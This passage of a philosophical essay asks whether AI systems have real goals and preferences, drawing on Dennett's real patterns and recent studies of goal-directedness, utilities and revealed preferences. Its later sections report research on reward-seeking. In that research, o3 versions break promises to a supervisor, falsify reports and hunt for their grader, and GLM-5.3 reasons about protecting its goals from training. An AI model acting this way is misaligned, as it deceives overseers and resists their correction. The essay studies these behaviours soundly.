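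A mouse that wrongly believes there is cheese in the grid might search it systematically, and an observer could predict its path from its goal and belief together. MEG does not capture this because it calculates utilities in the actual grid. The general framework of Orseau and colleagues can, since their agents may have an uncertain or mistaken model of their surroundings.

In the next objection, a stone that craves cheese but can't move takes the place of the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero result may already answer this objection.

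Finally, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the zero result applies, because the mouse's choices do lead to different states, which happen to have the same utility. Their doubt is reasonable given the wording of the result, which requires that the decisions have no causal influence on the utility. But the proof needs only that all behaviours achieve the same expected utility. That holds here, so the score is again zero. If the modeller assigns higher utility to being swallowed later, the behaviours will differ in utility and the score may rightly be positive.

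### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's other main objection is harder to answer. They ask how anyone can distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that pursues the same goal with one more condition. For example, does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it settle for cream cheese, or for cheese it could eat only tomorrow? The zero result doesn't help distinguish these goals, because the mouse can affect all of these outcomes.

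A penalty for description length often decides between a general goal and a more specific one. Suppose that specifying mozzarella rather than cheese in general takes five extra bits. If the mouse also heads for cheddar, the mozzarella goal takes more bits to state and predicts worse. Suppose instead that the mouse moves at random when only cheddar is present. A cheese-goal model that gives each step towards cheddar a probability of 0.7, and each of the other three moves 0.1, then needs on average about 0.62 more bits per move than treating all four moves as equally likely. After nine such moves, this difference outweighs the five extra bits needed to specify mozzarella.

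An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same problem without a penalty. In CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns, an agent has to reach a goal while a wind blows it towards a cliff. With a goal region three squares long, the best policy scored 16.8 nats for the official goal. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score rose to 33.6, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal square.

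MEG doesn't penalise complex utility functions, and stating the network's weights would take far more than the 24 bits it gains. But naming one square out of forty takes only 5.3 bits. If a goal that simple accounts for most of the gain, it is the better description even after subtracting those bits. Without some safeguard, any deterministic system would get the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues guard against this by measuring goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they mention a complexity penalty as an alternative.

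The penalty can't settle every case. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow and always ends up with cheese. If everything yellow in its grid is cheese and all the cheese is yellow, the goals of finding yellow things and finding cheese predict every move equally well. The description of one goal may be one or two bits shorter, but so small a difference shouldn't count for much. Adding a yellow brick to the grid could distinguish the two goals. If no trial could, Dennett would say of the mouse, as he did of Ella, that there may be no further fact about which one it has.

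### Is it all in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these and other objections that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They say a score reveals only how a system relates to the framework someone uses to model it.

No single number measures how goal-directed a mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, and Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective. But a relation between a system and a framework is still partly a fact about the system. Observers who agree on the grid, the goal and the possible moves will all get 0.19 nats for the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, and a different value if the mouse changes its behaviour.

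Tests for intentional behaviour can fail to find it, although Rajcic and Søgaard also write that if we probe for it, "we will of course find instances of it". Orseau and colleagues considered four possible goals for the triangle that ran in circles, and the device description still scored better by more than 19 nats. A mouse that moves uniformly at random has a MEG of zero for every goal.

Dennett's view fits these results better. Observers choose which patterns to look for, as Jones and Brown did, and the data determine whether they find them. The same data can contain several patterns at different levels of detail. McAllister's example is sea level. It is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates, 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of gravity, and 0.2 metres higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other.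 Oceanographers don't have to decide which of these is *the* pattern in their measurements. Likewise, an observer of the mouse may find both a strong preference for food and a slight one for mozzarella in the same record.

Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion holds up only as a case against the literal reading, on which a goal is an item inside the system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They infer that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to find it. The failure of one kind of probe is limited evidence for such a general claim. But a pattern realist could accept the claim anyway, because an observer who ran the networks on test data could tell the two groups apart from their behaviour.

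Rajcic and Søgaard also worry about practicality. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But they acknowledge that failing to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

### A language model in the maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines behaviour and internal states together. The researchers put GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in the place of the mouse. It received a text map of a grid and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids had sides of 7 to 15 cells and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

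Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Every move was optimal in open grids, compared with 67% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the goal square was guiding the moves.

A useless key also affected the model's behaviour. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A description that gives the model a strong preference for the goal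 and a weak one for keys may therefore be better than one that mentions only the goal.

They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activations. A probe applied before the model began its written reasoning correctly classified about 70% of the grid's cells as wall, open floor, goal and so on. It usually placed the model's own position and the goal within two steps of their true locations. Another probe, applied just after the reasoning, predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Predictions of the first five moves were best when the probe was applied before the reasoning, but even then it got all five right in only 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

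If we treat the decoded map as the model's beliefs, we can run a test like the one for the mouse that wrongly thinks there is cheese. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four directions often lead towards a goal, so a random move would also be optimal on the decoded map fairly often. Across all moves, the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded one did (87% against 82.5%). The decoded map did better when the researchers counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions, but allowing more positions makes agreement easier. A fair comparison would penalise this flexibility,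 as description length does.

It is also unclear whether the model *uses* the information that the probes found. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. So there is strong behavioural evidence for a preference here, but still only weak evidence for a matching internal mechanism.

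### Able but unwilling

A mouse that fails to reach the cheese may be uninterested, or it may just be bad at mazes. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

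In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, but the model can measure as many times as it needs to. With four blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest two make one of 17. Suppose a model, when tested on measuring alone, is accurate enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but the towers it actually builds average 16.3. It has gained 1.3 centimetres over random choice out of the 1.8 it was capable of, so its score is 0.72. A model that measured badly could still score 1 by making full use of the ability it had.

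Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait.

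The formula is undefined for the stone and the black hole, although Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach might deal with them. No behaviour beats chance in either case, so the numerator and denominator are both zero.

The willingness score measures only how much of an ability a system uses, although willingness sounds closer to caring than predictability does. Adding "really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance, and adding "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" reduced it. A person who cared about the towers might respond similarly, but a programmer could lower the simulated mouse's score by making it stop to sniff less often.

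A low score may also reflect a competing preference. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and they point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement may therefore be pursuing brevity consistently. To find out, an observer would have to look for preferences that aren't in the instructions.

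## Large language models: preferences acquired in training

Several groups have looked for preferences that language models bring to a task from their training. Their results are easy to misread because what a model "wants" can mean the quantity its training minimised, the wishes of a character it is playing, or a tendency the model keeps whichever character it plays.

### What training minimises

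A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers adjust the network to lower its average surprisal on a huge collection of existing text:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, or weights. The free-energy principle describes stable systems as minimising surprisal, but this does not by itself show that a language model prefers predictable text.

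Lowering surprisal in pretraining doesn't amount to having a preference, because a preference has to rank outcomes that the system can affect. The text already exists, and nothing the network does in pretraining can change which token comes next. It can lower its surprisal only by predicting better, just as an animal that has already smelled something can only revise its belief about whether food is near.

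The way models generate text also counts against the idea that they prefer predictable text. Suppose a model gives one next word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If an operator samples from these probabilities, the less likely word appears a tenth of the time, and the average surprisal is 0.47 bits. A system that preferred predictable text would always choose the more likely word, for an average of 0.15 bits. An operator can make a model do this by changing a setting, but the operator is then the one making the choice.

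After pretraining, developers usually train the model further to act as a helpful assistant, and its own answers now affect its score. One common method raises the average reward $r(y)$ for the model's answers $y$, minus a penalty of $\beta$ for every nat by which its distribution diverges from the pretrained one, $P_0$. The best distribution under this trade-off is

$$P(y) = \frac{P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} P_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

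If two answers were equally likely before this training, and one earns 1 more unit of reward, then with $\beta = 0.5$ its probability rises to 88%. The reward affects the probabilities much as a prior preference would. But the formula describes only the probabilities that training is meant to produce, and systems that work very differently inside could all produce them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward.

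### The model and its characters

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer questions about its preferences in the role of various American politicians. Its preferences as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its preferences as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Each politician's answers may form a real pattern, but a modeller who ascribed any one set of preferences to the weights would be wrong when the prompt named someone else.

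Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss the same problem for intentions in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. If someone tells a model to play a deceitful character, it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive anyone or is just following instructions about a piece of fiction. They also warn against mistaking a reflex for a goal. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably responding to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything.

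Their remedy is to change the situation and see what happens. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably learned only that whining gets the door opened. The helpful assistant is also a character, although developers have trained the model to play it by default. A tendency should count as a preference of the trained system only if it survives changes of role, wording and task.

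### A utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues did the best-known work on whether models have preferences of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They then showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times.

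To turn the answers into a utility function, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean, with its own variance. Let $m$ be the mean utility of $x$ minus that of $y$, and let $v$ be their two variances added together. The model should then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

in which $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

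The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$, and $z$ to $x$. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

There are 124,750 pairs among 500 outcomes, so listing the preferred outcome in each pair takes 124,750 bits, one per pair. A ranking of the outcomes takes about 3,800 bits. If the ranking predicts 94% of the choices, listing the exceptions takes about 41,000 more, for a total of roughly 45,000. This is much shorter than the full list, so the pattern easily passes Dennett's test.

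Whether it beats the best rival is less clear, because the model's answer has no consequences. A rule that gives the letter of whichever description sounds more favourable might do as well. But some results suggest that models combine their rankings with beliefs about the world. For the larger models, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average of the utilities for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances of winning. Models also valued situations roughly according to how likely they were to lead to good ones. This pattern no longer held when the researchers substituted unrealistic odds, under which hard work made promotion less likely. A model could have learned from human writing that people speak well of hard work, but that would not so easily explain the result about elections.

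Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still failed to predict almost 40% of the answers.

### Changing the wording

The utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated when Mazeika and colleagues made superficial changes: translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, or putting the questions after long extracts of software code.

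The order of the options did matter. Asked to choose between \$3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose \$10,000 over the car, and the car over \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they found that averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better. Their interpretation is reasonable, and it only slightly lengthens the description of the model's preferences by adding that the model picks A when two outcomes are close in utility.

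*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study of moral dilemmas, using four models and four versions of each prompt, and finds that an apparent difference between the models' moral preferences came from the wording of the prompt. The earlier prompt asked for advice ("Should I pull the lever?"), always put "Yes" before "No", and named the famous scenarios without describing them. Without those features, GPT-4o and the reasoning models all gave utilitarian answers to the trolley dilemma 99–100% of the time.

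Numerical judgements seem less coherent than choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. The difference between two such prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. No single utility function fit the models' answers. This doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, but it shows that a model's answers can be coherent in one format but not in another.

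### Choosing a task and then doing it

People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another, so economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the principles that models endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) objects that these scenarios were hypothetical too. The models only said what they would do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated preferences from choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

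Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then made the models carry them out. In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Three of the jobs were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones, even when the outputs for both kinds of job were the same length.

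In another experiment, each model chose one question to answer from each of 900 pairs. The questions came from ten categories, and Wang and colleagues scored each category on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The gap between the most and least popular categories was typically over 600 points, or odds of about 32 to 1. Models avoided requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations. In a larger set of questions, they also avoided, by 310 points, those where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

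Nearly every model's favourite category of questions was "leisure". To create these questions, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to work out what questions would have prompted that writing. The models mostly wrote contemplative essays, often about memory or attention. This looks like the best evidence yet that models prefer to produce what they would produce anyway, but they may have favoured the leisure questions for being better written. A language model wrote those questions, while the others came from the website Quora, and Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions. Someone would have to polish the Quora questions to separate these explanations.

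Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that the aims of training don't easily explain them. They could not test this because they had no access to the models before post-training. More capable models again had fewer cycles in their choices between questions. But when models chose between samples of professional work, this trend largely disappeared once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured one position on the screen.

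An aversion to tedium would make a good real pattern, because one short statement could cover many jobs. But the experiment included only three tedious jobs, and a rule that lists them is about as short. The aversion would have an advantage over that rule if it also predicted what models do with untested jobs, such as numbering pages or copying out addresses.

### A preferred outcome as a reward

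Someone who prefers one outcome to another should usually work harder when offered the one she prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of seven language models. They first had the models choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities, and fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues did. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing.

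The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked near the top, and the other named one it had ranked near the bottom. A panel of other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the prompts.

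The table shows how often the judges favoured one side in this and three other comparisons. The last column, added for this report, gives the bits that someone would save per comparison by knowing which side was which, if the same rate applied throughout.

| Difference between the two prompts | Share of wins | Bits saved per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome rather than dispreferred | 51.2% | 0.0004 |
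| Strong appeal for effort rather than none | 76.8% | 0.22 |
| "World-class" writer rather than "skilled" | 61.2% | 0.04 |
| Harmful outcome rather than none | 40.5% | 0.03 |

The 8,400 comparisons of preferred and dispreferred outcomes would save about 3.5 bits in total, fewer than it takes to state the rate. The appeal for effort would save over 1,800 bits in the same number of comparisons. So the models could write better when the prompt led them to, and the judges could detect the improvement, but the models' own preferences made no detectable difference.

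Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation. That seems right if "motivation" means something that carries over from choosing to working. Harmful outcomes did make the models' essays worse, even though the sponsor was equally imaginary. This weakens a possible defense of the utilities, that no model had reason to believe in the sponsor. For a pattern realist, the same preference is a real pattern in the models' choices but not in their essays.

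### Pleasing the grader

A preference can also be hard to identify because two possible preferences predict the same behaviour. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt at a task. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and one that tries to please the grader will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish these preferences by changing what a model believes.

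They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. The documents for one copy implied that the grader prefers a certain feature of computer code while another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two. Let $p_1$ be how often the feature appears in code from the first copy, and $p_2$ how often it appears in code from the second. The measure is the gap in log-odds:

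$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its prompt may not believe what it reads, or may suspect a test. They made the authorities' preferences conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

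To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then studied four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. The features were stylistic, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the gap hardly changed.

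Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds.

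With 300 trials in each condition, a description of the late version's choices would be about 300 bits shorter if it took into account that version's beliefs about the grader instead of using one overall rate of promise-breaking. For the early version, it would be about 13 bits shorter. Two separate rates would fit the promises just as well, but they would not account for the quotation marks, or for another test in which the late version falsified reports much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. A single preference for the grader's approval covers all of these, as Jonathan Bennett's unity condition requires.

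This is some of the strongest evidence for a preference in a language model, because the researchers changed a belief and the model's behaviour changed with it. But it concerns unreleased versions of one model, and the increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks. They also don't try to distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else.

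### Why narrow preferences save fewer bits

Training can also fail to produce the broad preference that developers want. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, which develops Claude, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

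A narrow preference shortens the description of a model's behavior less than a broad one does, because it predicts fewer choices and the description must also specify where it applies. Suppose a model is used in forty kinds of situation, and a preference takes 20 bits to state and saves 5 bits in each kind where it holds. If it holds in all forty, it saves 200 bits, or 180 after subtracting the 20 needed to state it. If it holds in only four, it saves 20 bits, the same number needed to state it. Specifying those four kinds takes about 16 more bits, so the description is longer than one without the preference.

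Specifying where a preference holds takes fewer bits when the situations have something obvious in common. "On coding tasks" is a short description, so a preference that holds only on those tasks can still be a real pattern. Kindness that appears only with certain phrasings probably isn't a real pattern if nobody can describe those phrasings except by listing them. High precision doesn't rule this problem out, because a preference can be extremely sharp even if it holds in only four situations.

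### Interpreting a model's desires

Philosophers disagree about how much structure a system needs before it has desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as text. Their main example is a simulated town whose residents run on an older OpenAI model. One resident began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and changed its plans to suit them.

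Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute interpretationism to Davidson and Dennett. On this view, having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways an interpreter can make sense of as rational. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that little would unify all those conversations without the party. This is nearly Bennett's condition, and they note that interpretationists such as Dennett also require an explanation by beliefs and desires to be *better* than one that treats the system as a physical object or an artefact. A pattern realist can agree that the preference for the party was real in that record.

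They also consider dispositionalism, on which a desire is a tendency to act in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. On that view, their best candidate for the desire is a sentence in the agent's memory. This resembles the stored target of 77 turns a minute in a computerised governor, but the sentence affects many different actions, so mentioning the goal shortens the description of behaviour more. But editing the sentence would replace the party with another goal, so the preference belongs more to the agent and its files than to the language model inside.

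In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants to identify such attitudes from a system's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and supposes. To avoid arguing about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes, so that even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of reaching 70 degrees. Under pattern realism, which is stricter, the thermostat has a preference only if attributing one to it shortens the description.

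Chalmers argues that finding a content inside a system doesn't show whether the system believes it, wants it or merely supposes it. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to read utilities from models' internal activity, and in the larger models these utilities predicted choices almost as well as the fitted ones did. But the activity could be a belief about how highly people generally rate an outcome. To show that it works as a desire, someone would have to change the activity and find that the model's actions change while its answers about human opinion stay the same.

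In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) similarly divide the question into whether models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. The evidence on preferences suggests that dispositions are harder to establish, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still write no better when offered a chance at the outcome it ranks highest.

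Linguists have had a related argument about Dennett. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics of their view that grammatical structures are real patterns in both brains and language models. Two critics, Nefdt and Ladyman, pointed out that complex patterns arise from simple rules in the Game of Life, and suggested that Futrell and Mahowald had things partly backwards. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better analogy, because the workings beneath a belief are messy and perhaps nothing in the head consistently corresponds to it. Another critic, Millière, was more hopeful that studying a model's mechanisms will reveal which algorithms it uses. Futrell and Mahowald expect less tidy answers, and warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

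Their reply also applies to preferences, but it doesn't show that language models have any. A grammar makes the description of a model's output much shorter because it predicts sentences on almost every subject, but each preference has to be justified separately by how much it shortens that description.

### Passive models and agents

Supporters of active inference have a reason of their own to doubt that language models want anything. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Karl Friston and colleagues contrast generative AI with living things. An organism's generative model has to predict and control the effects of its actions, because the organism's life depends on them. Pezzulo and colleagues call AI systems passive because these systems learn from data without intervening in the world to test their predictions.

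This describes pretraining accurately, but it fits less well now that models work as agents, running programs and reading the results before deciding what to do next. Wang and colleagues gave their models "free time" with a command line and web access. Some drew fractals, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The more capable models tended to use the tools more. Futrell and Mahowald allow that simple next-word predictors might have no goals of their own, while an agent may be in a setting that requires them.

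A system that can act on the world can have a preference in the full sense, with ranked outcomes and predicted results. But acting doesn't answer the other half of the objection, which concerns staying alive. Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese, in *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), argue that an artificial agent would need self-sustaining patterns of interaction with its surroundings before anything could be relevant to it. They don't rule out building such an agent, because they think the free-energy principle can help to model these patterns. A coding agent, by contrast, stops when it loses its connection, and someone can restart it from the same file.

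### Does anything matter to the model?

On Kathryn Nave's account, that file is decisive because a model's weights don't decay when the model isn't running, and nothing the model does rebuilds them. An agent that earned money to pay for its own servers would depend on its success, but only in the way the grid control centre does. The talk abstract *Does anything matter to an LLM?* starts from something more modest, the possibility of success and failure. Training supplies a standard of success, but that standard belongs to the developers unless the model also evaluates its own actions by it.

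On Bennett Helm's account, caring is a pattern of emotions focused on something. A language model can write that it is worried about a deadline and relieved to have met it, but these words are poor evidence of caring because it can write them equally well for any character. Helm's pattern should also carry over to new situations, and here the results of Zhou and Ackerman count against caring, because someone who cared about saving lives would probably try harder when lives depended on her essay.

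The theory that caring needs caring parts gives another negative answer. *Desire homuncularism* suggests that the goals of language models may be as "thin" as a thermostat's, even if their models of the world are rich. It borrows the philosopher Keith Frankish's description of them as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". A thin goal is easy to satisfy by faking the evidence for it. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 sometimes searched for the program that would grade them, in up to a third of trials on some tests. One would expect this from a system whose goal was a score, though people also cheat in examinations they care about.

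A system passes Haugeland's test if it holds itself to a standard. The late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so it wasn't holding itself to honesty. A model that kept its promises whatever it believed about the grader would be a better candidate, but it might just have a firm habit. To pass, it would also have to treat a broken promise as something to put right.

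None of these experiments bears directly on whether models feel anything, and Wang and colleagues explicitly take no position on it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if desiring something requires a disposition to take pleasure in it, and artificial systems can't be conscious, then such systems have no desires. They reject that theory of desire, partly because a person could act from duty without pleasure. Even if they are right about desire, it is still possible that nothing matters to a system without feeling.

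### Protecting values from training

Language models sometimes behave more as if they had something at stake. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that, according to its reasoning, its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

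Mazeika and colleagues had found something similar in stated preferences. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to rate such a future lower the more strongly they held the original preference. The researchers cautioned that this didn't show models actively resisting change.

A model may try to protect its values without caring about them, although a person who does this usually cares. The model needs only a goal and some knowledge of training. If it ranks futures by how well they serve the goal, and believes that training could remove the goal from its successors, it will rank acting to keep the goal above letting it be removed. A chess program protects its queen for the same kind of reason. This reasoning would follow whether or not anything mattered to the system, and a model could also have learned it from the many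 stories and papers about AI systems that protect their goals.

Retraining doesn't make a model precarious either. It changes what the model does, but developers can keep the old weights, and the new ones persist without the model doing anything to maintain them. The developers' values or the users' safety could be at stake without anything being at stake for GLM-5.3.

Researchers could test whether the behaviour reflects a real preference by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They would train one copy of the model to believe that its current answers will shape its successors, and another to believe that they won't. If only the first copy changed its answers to protect a goal, and did so across many goals and kinds of task, attributing to it a preference about future values would shorten the description of what it does. If it did so only in a few familiar scenarios, a list of those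 scenarios would probably be the shorter description.
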